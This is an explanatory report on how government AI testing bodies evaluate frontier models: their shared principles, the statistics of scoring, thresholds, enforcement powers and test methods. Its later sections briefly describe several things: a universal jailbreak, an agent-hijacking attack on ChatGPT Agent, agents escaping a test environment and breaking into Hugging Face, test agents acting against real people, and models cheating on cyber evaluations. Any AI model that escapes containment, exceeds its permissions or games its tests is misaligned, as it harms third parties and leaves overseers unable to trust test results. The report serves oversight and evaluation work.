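# Operating principles for government AI safety testing bodies

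## Government AI testing bodies and their six shared principles

A government AI testing body is a public institute or office whose technical staff evaluate advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. Britain set up its own, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and the European Union has a safety unit in its AI Office. In November 2024, ten of these bodies formed a network and agreed that assessments of the risks from advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These principles are uncontroversial in the abstract, but applying them to a particular model is difficult because testers have limited time and money and their findings could help an attacker.

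### What a testing body does

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its researchers test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and work on finding and remedying faults. They ask, for instance, how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold up against misuse, whether it behaves as its developer intended, and whether it could carry out AI research or copy itself without human help. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of such a model before its developer releases it.

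CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's newest name, lists its tasks. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and represents US interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

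Neither body can do much to compel a company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews; access resumed after 17 days. British ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute also cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release when a test finds something dangerous. Wählisch (2026) urges the German government to plan around this limit in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.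 The UK institute does not appear to want such powers. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

### The ten members

The ten bodies founded a group, here called the Network, that brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that suggest ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI and help governments and society understand them. It named four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualified each priority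 with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

The number of members does not match the number of such bodies worldwide. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute that is not among the ten members, although the EU's membership gives Germany an indirect link.

### How a test of a language model works

A language model takes in text and produces text, and most tests of one follow the same steps. The evaluator starts with a set of test items, each a question or task with a way to tell success from failure. A program puts each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and sends it to the model along with settings such as how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Another program scores the output. For a multiple-choice question, it only has to compare letters. For a free-text answer, the evaluator often uses a judge model, a second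 language model that grades the answer against a written rubric, and has people grade a sample of the same answers to check the judge. An automated evaluation is a test in which no human decides whether individual answers are right. A benchmark is a ready-made set of items with its own scoring rules.

The same model can do well or badly on the same items depending on how the evaluator sets up the test. A prompt may confuse it, a safeguard may make it refuse, or a tight limit on reasoning may cut its work short. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows the level of ability that the evaluator wants to measure. Someone studying what a criminal could do with a model wants its best performance, while someone studying a customer-service product wants its ordinary performance. The July 2026 *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,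 Evaluation and Science (the Network had changed its name by then) says that too little elicitation hides abilities that the model has, and that too much tuning can fit the test rather than the ability behind it.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next, even at the settings that ought to make them most predictable. Evaluators therefore run several attempts, or trials, at each item, and then have to decide how to combine them. Take a model that solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time, independently on each try, and give it five tries per task:

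- If the score is the average over all tries, the model gets 30%.
- If one success in five is enough, it gets 83% (one minus 0.7 to the fifth power).
- If it has to succeed on at least three of the five, it gets 16%.

All these figures are correct. The evaluator should consider the 83% when an attacker can retry without penalty, but should not give that figure alone to a user who needs the tool to work nearly every time.

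Any score comes from a limited sample of tasks, and a confidence interval gives the range of scores compatible with the data. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, and so scores 60%. For a score *p* on *n* questions, with one try at each, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.5 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. A second model that scores 65% may not be better, on this evidence alone. The evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the width of the interval.

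How wide the interval should be depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, centres on the distinction between "benchmark accuracy", the model's performance on exactly these questions, and "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. With *n* questions and *k* tries at each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*), where *B* is the variance in the model's success rate from one question to another and *W* is the average variance between tries at the same question. Extra tries shrink only the second term. For benchmark accuracy the first term drops out, because the questions are fixed. If a model scored 60% on the 200 questions and gave the same answer to each question on every try, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 60%, but the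 interval for its generalized accuracy would still run from about 53% to 67%.

As a result, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark but not across the wider universe of questions. The same average score can also reflect different levels of consistency. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on formal logic problems, but they were more consistent across repeated tries at individual table questions than at individual logic questions.

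A precise score can still mislead if the test is not valid. A valid test measures what it claims to measure, and its result holds outside the test. One common threat to validity is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the score. To judge danger from a valid score, an evaluator also needs a risk model, an explicit account of how the measured capability could lead to real harm. Acting on that judgment requires a threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due. The six principles of 2024 cover every step from score to response, but most of what the Network has written since covers only the score.

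### The 2024 joint statement

The six principles come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, dated 20 November 2024, the day before the Network's formal launch in San Francisco. The members call them "key aspects" of risk assessment.

An assessment is actionable if it can directly inform measures to reduce the risk. The members mainly suggest defining risk tolerance levels or thresholds in advance and estimating risk against them, so that a given finding corresponds to a given set of measures. The members also allow testers to focus on priority areas, which they may choose by how severe or likely the harm is, or by how well society could withstand it.

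Transparency applies to methods as well as results, "to the greatest extent possible". The members recognise that requirements will vary with the risk and the organisation doing the work, and that handling sensitive information has to take account of safety, privacy and commercial interests.

Comprehensiveness is the most demanding of the six principles. Testers should use a variety of methods and connect any estimate of a model's potential risk to the impact that risk would have in a system in real use. They should also consider the downstream effects of people adopting such systems at scale. The estimates should be falsifiable and balanced, which for the members includes considering AI's potential benefits, such as progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Few single tests could come close to meeting all these requirements, so it makes more sense to apply the principle to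 a testing programme than to any one evaluation.

A multistakeholder assessment should include the views of companies, civil society, academia and government, both when testers carry it out and when they interpret its results. The members ask computer scientists to work with experts in the field relevant to each risk, and they want to involve the people the risk may directly affect.

Under the iterative principle, testers should repeat assessments at regular intervals, during development and before deployment, and someone should monitor the system after release and use what they learn in the next assessment. Oddly, the plainest statement that risk assessments should inform concrete decisions appears under this principle rather than under "actionable".

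Finally, reproducibility requires enough documentation for independent third-party evaluators to replicate, verify and validate the work. Like transparency, it applies only "to the extent possible". The members do not rank the six principles or explain what a tester should do when two of them conflict. For example, openness about a test of biological weapons knowledge can conflict with handling that knowledge safely.

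The 2024 joint statement creates no duty for developers or governments and sets up no procedure for checking whether members follow its six principles. It uses "should" throughout, and members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with international and domestic frameworks. By contrast, evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must be shown to be valid and reproducible, as the Network's July 2026 guide notes. The joint statement is useful because it records what ten governments' technical bodies think a good risk assessment looks like, so anyone can compare their later work against it.

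### New names and a narrower subject

Within thirteen months of the joint statement, the UK body, the US body and the Network no longer had the word "safety" in their names.

Britain moved first, turning its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the change, along with a new team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That may well be true of its daily work, since its chair described the focus as security from the start. But the announcement put two subjects outside that focus, which matters for the principle that testing bodies should cover a broad range of harms.

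In June 2025, the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he presented the move as a break with censorship and regulation, and told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks and voluntary standards. Wählisch sees this as proof of how easily a new administration can redirect such an institute. By October 2026 the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming seems to have changed little, since the task list on the body's page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The body issued its 2026 testing guidance as CAISI, which is still the handier name.

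The Network followed in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The UK became Network Coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The membership stayed the same, but the subject shifted from assessing risk to measuring what models can do.

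The first product of the new focus appeared on 13 February 2026, when the Network published the results of the San Diego talks in AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It contains eight areas of agreement:

- Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.
- They should report methods, choices and justifications in a way that lets others replicate the results.
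- They should match elicitation to the purpose, whether that is best-case performance or expected real-world use.
- They should build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts of what the model did, even when resources are short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in a report.
- They should make the headline findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
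- They should consider performance across languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from one to another.

The UK and US accounts differ on how firm the agreement is. The UK text presents the principles as consensus areas for evaluations in general, though not as an exhaustive list. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the same list a "preliminary consensus" and ties it to automated evaluations. It also says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The other nine members did not sign up to those aims in the joint statement.

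The members also listed five unresolved questions. The first was whether evaluations should use risk models at all, given that many tests only measure performance on a public benchmark. The second was what evaluators should prioritize when money, people and time are short. The third was which information they should share, since a full account of a method might help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability. The last two were how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems, including their tools and surrounding software, as opposed to just the models inside them.

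The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members had published by July: Singapore's institute on testing systems, Canada's on what to share, and France's on priorities. The July announcement mentions no companion piece on report templates or risk models. The gap on risk models is more serious, because the 2024 joint statement assumed that an assessment connects a model's abilities to real-world harm, and fifteen months later the same bodies recorded that connection as an open question.

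### The first best-practice document and its limits

The Network completed its best-practice guide in July 2026, to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for businesses or governments. It builds on a draft that CAISI released for comment in January, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers, in order, choosing an objective, selecting a benchmark, eliciting the model's abilities, running the test and finding bugs in it.

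The scope is narrow, and the Network is candid about it. The guide deals with automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and with evaluators who use existing tests. It does not explain how to build a new one. It also leaves out several kinds of test:

- safeguard tests, or red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weak points
- agent tests, which measure how well a model pursues a long task on its own with tools such as a web browser
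- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, not whether it can
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with a model's help and with, say, an internet search alone
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model works at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, a method still taking shape

The Network focused on automated tests because they scale well and are probably the first that a new evaluator will run. Many of the practices also apply to agents. But the omitted methods address much of what a testing body most needs to know. The UK institute's research questions about safeguards, intended behaviour and autonomy, for example, largely require them. The Network plans to publish further guidance, next on agents.

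The Network's guide also places the interpretation of results out of scope. CAISI's draft has three parts, on objectives, on running the test, and on analysing and reporting the results, and the guide has counterparts only to the first two. Yet the Network's 2024 mission statement had named the interpretation of tests as an example of the guidance that members would work on together. The ten governments can now agree in some detail on how to produce test results, but each still decides for itself how to interpret them.

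That helps explain which of the six principles have advanced. Reproducibility has advanced the most because the guide turns it into working practice, with version numbers, full logs, and separate data for tuning and final scoring. The February agreement on reporting has advanced transparency, although what to withhold is still undecided. Both texts also discuss validity at length, though the joint statement barely mentions it.

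Only part of the "actionable" principle remains. Evaluators must know their purpose before they start, and the French paper on priorities advises them to ask which results would change the next step. But neither the February list nor the July guide mentions risk tolerance or a threshold for action. Comprehensiveness also remains only in part. The February list adds languages and cultures, and the guide recommends automated tests as one layer among several, but neither mentions the effects of adopting AI at scale.

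The multistakeholder and iterative principles have received the least attention. In the guide, subject-matter experts help develop rubrics, and evaluators may draw on such expertise to show that a benchmark is relevant to the evaluation's objective. Civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, but neither text calls for evaluators to consult them or the people a system might harm. The guide uses "iterative" to describe an evaluator refining a prompt or fixing a bug, whereas in 2024 it meant testing the model again and monitoring what happened after its release.

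## Tying each test to a decision and repeating it

A test is actionable if its result can settle, or at least influence, a decision about reducing a risk. Testers have to plan for this beforehand, because people who are free to interpret a score afterwards can find almost any result reassuring or alarming. The 2024 joint statement contains the elements of such a plan but does not put them in order. Testers need to name the decision and who makes it, write down how the measured ability could lead to harm, and set both the score that would trigger action and the action itself. Under the iterative principle, they also need to decide when to run the test again.

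### The decision and who takes it

In 2026, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they should start from the decision their work feeds into and the people who will use it, then ask which findings would change what happens next. If the answer is none, because the developer will release its model whatever the score and no government will act on it, the test isn't an actionable assessment, though it may still be worthwhile research.

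In a hypothetical case, a developer has built a model that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and must choose between opening it to everyone and limiting it to vetted customers. The developer decides, and the testing body advises. A high score on a test of this ability would favour limiting access, so the test could change the developer's decision. The same test would be much less useful to a health ministry deciding whether to pay hospitals to replace old software, because that decision depends on how exposed the hospitals are and on all the other models attackers can already get.

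The decision also affects how to test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state the context of use their results apply to. An open release would give access to people who rephrase the same harmful request hundreds of times, so testers advising on one should try many wordings of each request.

INESIA recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where they show a signal. This saves a lot of work when a model is far from any worrying level. Suppose testers give a model 20 expert tasks and it solves none. A model able to solve 14% of such tasks would fail all 20 only about one time in twenty (0.86 to the twentieth power), so the true rate is probably below 14%. If action is due when a model can solve 50%, the testers can stop there, but they would need the full test if the model had solved eight or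 ten.

The EU has a similar provision in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A light test can only do that if the elicitation is good, because a score of zero out of 20 means little if the model refused to try.

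### Risk models and the case against requiring them

In the invented case, the risk model might start with someone of modest skill who gets access to the AI model and persuades it to bypass its safeguards. The model then finds and exploits a flaw in a company's network, and the intruder does damage that they could not have done alone. The test measures only the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so the other steps have to be assessed with other evidence.

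Writing the chain as a formula shows how much depends on the rest. Let *N* be the number of attacks per year that people attempt with the model, *q* the share that get past its safeguards, *p*₁ the success rate with the model's help and *p*₀ the success rate without it. Then

extra successful attacks per year = *N* × *q* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, safeguards fail 10% of the time, and the success rate is 20% with the model and 5% without it, the model adds 15 successful attacks a year. If the government will tolerate only 10 added attacks a year, the success rate with the model can be no higher than 15%. If safeguards fail only 5% of the time, that limit rises to 25%. A capability threshold therefore depends on an assumption about safeguards, and testers should revise the threshold when the safeguards change.

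All of these inputs are hard to get, which is one reason the Network's members have not agreed that every evaluation needs a risk model. The AI Security Institute noted an advantage of risk models in February 2026: at their best, they make evaluations address concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. The objection was about public benchmarks, which often do not measure risk.

The EU AI Office's safety unit has since contributed a post to the Network's series. The Canadian post refers readers to it for more on which "opportunities or risks" an evaluation tests a model against, which could include tests of a model's benefits. Elsewhere the AI Office has put more emphasis on risk models. In February 2026 its staff and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risks without excessive burden, according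 to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* by Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), treats this as a problem of proportion. On that view, it is hard to justify requiring a developer to run a test that gives no information about a risk, even if the burden is small. The AI Office has also hired the consultancy Technopolis Group and its partners to develop risk models and matching evaluations for enforcing the AI Act.

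Good risk models often don't exist, which is a more serious objection than the one about benchmarks. *A call for better risk modelling*, an essay that argues for many more of them, concedes that many essential risks have no solid standard model and that most existing models are open to harsh criticism. It contrasts this with nuclear engineering and aviation, where rigorous probabilistic methods are common. A weak model can do harm by making a guess look precise. A June 2025 meeting on risk tiers, whose conclusions Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published as AIGI (2025), sensibly concluded that risk managers should use numbers where modelling is possible. Where the error bars would be unacceptably wide, they should work systematically through scenarios or sources of risk and state the level of risk clearly.

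The February disagreement looks smaller once the purpose of a test is clear. Someone comparing two models' general knowledge needs no theory of harm. But anyone who cites a result as a reason to release, restrict or fix a model is relying on some account of how that ability leads to harm, and it is better to write that account down so others can criticize it. It can be a paragraph long. Exploratory tests, in which people probe a model for surprises, are a fair exception, because testers can't write a risk model for a danger they haven't imagined, though they can write one when they find it.

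### Fixing the threshold and the response

Many developers already publish commitments of this kind. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models grow more capable, more than double the number a year earlier. Christopher Painter describes the idea in his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. A developer names specific capabilities it would not be ready to handle safely today and turns them into a series of escalating thresholds. When a model crosses one, stricter requirements apply.

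It helps to agree on the response before the test, because a developer with a launch date will have a strong incentive afterwards to judge a borderline score acceptable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested illustrating the link between a test result and the response with example scenarios in which a model would reach the limit of tolerable risk, which makes it harder to move that limit later. A threshold may be secret, as one US threshold is, but the people who have to act on it must know it.

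Companies also keep some flexibility through "marginal-risk" clauses in their safety frameworks, which let a developer judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. Signatories of the EU code discussed these clauses with the AI Office in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. There is a real argument for this approach, and the formula above already accounts for it, because *p*₀ rises when rival models also help attackers. But if every developer measures itself against the others, the overall risk can grow considerably without any of them exceeding its own risk threshold.

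Even a firm threshold needs a rule for dealing with uncertainty. Suppose the developer and the testing body in the invented case agree that if a model solves at least 50% of the expert tasks, the developer will limit it to vetted customers until its safeguards pass a new test. The test has 150 tasks, with one try at each. One candidate model solves 62, or 41%, and another solves 66, or 44%. The formula in the previous section gives 95% confidence intervals of about 33% to 49% for the first model and 36% to 52% for the second.

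If the rule uses only the score, both models fall short of 50% and the developer can open both to everyone. If it uses the upper bound of the interval, the first model narrowly passes but the developer has to limit access to the second, because of a gap of four tasks. A third possible rule is to act only when the lower bound reaches 50%, which would suit someone who wants proof of danger before accepting any restrictions. The next table applies all three rules to four possible results.

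| Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval | Rule on the score | Rule on the upper bound | Rule on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 41% | 33–49% | open | open | open |
| 66 | 44% | 36–52% | open | limit | open |
| 80 | 53% | 45–61% | limit | limit | open |
| 90 | 60% | 52–68% | limit | limit | limit |

The rule based on the upper bound takes effect at 64 tasks, the rule based on the score at 75, and the rule based on the lower bound at 87. The effective threshold therefore ranges from 43% to 58% depending on the rule, even though the official threshold stays at 50%.

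The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. If a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, the score rule will wrongly let it through about 47% of the time, and the upper-bound rule only about 3% of the time. But the upper-bound rule raises more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40% would trigger it in about 28% of tests, compared with 1% for the score rule. The upper bound is the better choice for severe harms that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a pathogen, but it may not be for milder harms.

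The upper-bound rule also rewards better testing. With 600 tasks instead of 150, a score of 44% has an interval of about 40% to 48%, and the second model passes. A developer who believes its model is safe can pay for a larger test to show it. There is good reason to avoid the lower-bound rule, because under it a small, sloppy test would favour release.

The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers drew, not for poor elicitation. If better tools would have let the second model solve ten more tasks, the testers' estimate is too low whatever rule they use, and they should leave some margin for this when they set the threshold.

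### What each body can do with a bad result

The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers by article. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also make a provider withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and that the AI Office can evaluate models before their release.

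Under these rules, providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, from chemical and biological incidents to cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A bad test score is not in itself an offence, but it raises the question of whether the provider has done enough about the risk, and the AI Office can act if it has not. Companies that have signed the code must send the AI Office a report on the model's characteristics, risk assessment and safeguards before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The AI Office does not routinely test every model, but it can escalate to its own evaluation if it finds a provider's information insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*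 explains.

The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first, sending formal requests for information to providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

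It is uncertain how strictly the AI Office will enforce the AI Act. A Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a public letter on enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine. That seems right, and an order is also closer to what "actionable" means, because it can name the fault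 that the provider has to fix.

The UK institute and CAISI have nothing comparable, and their access has always rested on promises. *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that by April 2024 Britain had commitments from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to provide access to their technology. In the US, a 2026 executive order introduced pre-release security reviews for advanced systems, according to *The US and EU agree frontier AI models pose risks*, a post by LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments. But CAISI still works with developers through voluntary agreements. When it or the UK institute finds something dangerous, it can tell the developer, brief its own government and offer to test the fix.

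Bruno Sportisse heads Inria, the French computing research institute that takes part in INESIA. He argues that a body without legal powers has to earn its access. Evaluation will remain impossible if developers refuse to share information such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, according to Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*. In his view, developers will find it worth talking to evaluators who have their own test suites. By that reasoning, Britain is well placed, because its institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office has legal powers but a smaller team of testers. Its safety unit has over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

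### Fixes after government tests

Voluntary cooperation has led to security fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and its attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

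The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training the classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example.

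These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to publish and have an interest in looking responsive. They are still good evidence that tests can lead to fixes quickly, because they describe specific faults and repairs. But neither company described delaying or cancelling a release as a result, so the accounts provide no evidence that a government finding can stop a launch.

All of these findings came from attacks on safeguards or on a product's security. A developer can act on a working attack without a threshold, because the attack shows what is broken and the developer can try it again after the repair. A capability score of 44% doesn't point to any particular repair, so acting on it requires a risk model and a rule agreed in advance. The Network's July 2026 guide covers capability tests, which are harder to act on, and leaves out safeguard tests.

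### When to test again

A result applies to one version of a model, with certain safeguards and tools, at one time. Besides regular retests, the joint statement calls for monitoring after release that covers misuse of products built on the model and the model's interaction with other deployed systems. AIGI concludes more specifically that risk managers should assign a system to a risk tier at defined points, from before the main training run, when they can only estimate its capabilities, until after deployment. Each tier should have safeguards for each point. The EU code describes evaluations as integral to the whole life of a model, and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

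Repeating a test on a fixed schedule is a useful minimum, but it matters more to repeat it when something changes. The testers in the invented case might agree to run their test again every six months, and also whenever the developer updates the model, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a new tool. They should also retest when someone finds a new way to get more out of the old model, because an attacker with better software around the model can do more with it even if its weights haven't changed since it passed.

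A testing body has to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new. Developers update their models often, and no testing body could fully test every update. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a framework that would class a modified model as new based on changes in its behaviour. The framework is one of six reports that the European Commission (2025) lists as informing its work on general-purpose models. Behaviour is a better guide than the version number, which the developer chooses, but detecting a change in behaviour requires at least a light test.

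Retests also need enough tasks to detect a change. If one version scores 41% on 150 tasks and the next scores 44% on a fresh set of 150, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the update may have made the model better, worse or neither. Running both versions on the same tasks usually narrows the margin, but reusing tasks increases the risk of contamination, and changing them makes the scores less comparable.

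Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. Under the upper-bound rule, a model with a true success rate of 40% sets off the alarm in 28% of tests. Over four tests with fresh tasks each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 73%, even if the model never changes. Testers might then ignore occasional alarms, so it would be better to agree at the outset that a first alarm leads to a larger test within a fixed number of days, with the limit on access in force until then.

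Data on how people use a model after release can reveal things that no tester anticipated. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, the AI Office explained how such data can complement earlier evaluations. The developer holds nearly all of this data, so a testing body has to ask for it. The AI Office asked about monitoring in its first formal requests.

The AI Office has also opened reporting channels to people outside its staff, according to Help Net Security. Engineers, contractors and others with professional ties to a provider can report problems anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another company's model can file a complaint if they suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. The alternative to these channels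 is to wait for companies to disclose problems themselves. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

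## Choosing which risks and methods to cover

Thresholds and retests help only with risks that someone has decided to test. Under the "comprehensive" principle, testing bodies should cover a broad range of existing and potential harms, use a broad range of methods, and consider effects at scale. Scale matters because a fault too rare for any one user to notice can still hurt many people when millions rely on the same model.

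A testing programme can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. Its breadth depends on how many risk domains it covers, such as cyberattacks or fraud, how many methods it uses, whether it tests the model alone or the whole application that people use, and how many languages it works in. A body that asks a model multiple-choice questions in English about thirty risks covers many domains, but with only one method, in one language, and without testing the application.

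Six domains, five methods, two layers and ten languages make 600 combinations, which would take one person more than eleven years at a week each. No testing body can cover every combination, so in practice a comprehensive programme is one whose staff choose well and state what they left out.

### What each method shows, misses and costs

Automated question sets are usually the cheapest tests to run. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could be used for legitimate chemistry or to poison people. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. When the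 models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they still usually answered it. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where a model saw high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern.

Most of the cost of a question set comes at the start, when experts write and check it. After that, testing each new model takes only some computing and a check on the grading. If 30 models each answer 600 questions, a chemist who spent five minutes on each of the 18,000 answers would need 1,500 hours to mark them by hand.

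But a correct answer shows only that the model has the knowledge. Scale wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, and accuracy is at best indirect evidence of that, since the novice may not be able to follow the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading also draws evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, and away from the ones they care about.

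Agent tasks show whether a model can do the work itself, using tools. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes 50 such tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. The UK researchers split that ability into smaller skills, and they often build mock websites and networks to test such skills. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to study how attackers could hijack an agent working in it, according to a March briefing by NIST (2026).

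These environments take engineers a long time to build, and they have to be secure. During one UK cyber test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a "pass" may mean that the model found a shortcut. Tests can also understate what agents can do, since agents solved harder tasks when the institute raised the limit on computing.

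Automated tests of both kinds often miss the upper limit of what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute supplements its more than 80 automated cyber tests with expert red-teaming, which it calls "expert probing" in its cyber work. Teams of cyber and AI specialists push a model as far as they can and look for the least human help an agent needs to finish a task. In its work on crime, the institute has specialists play criminals and uses what they find to design automated tests.

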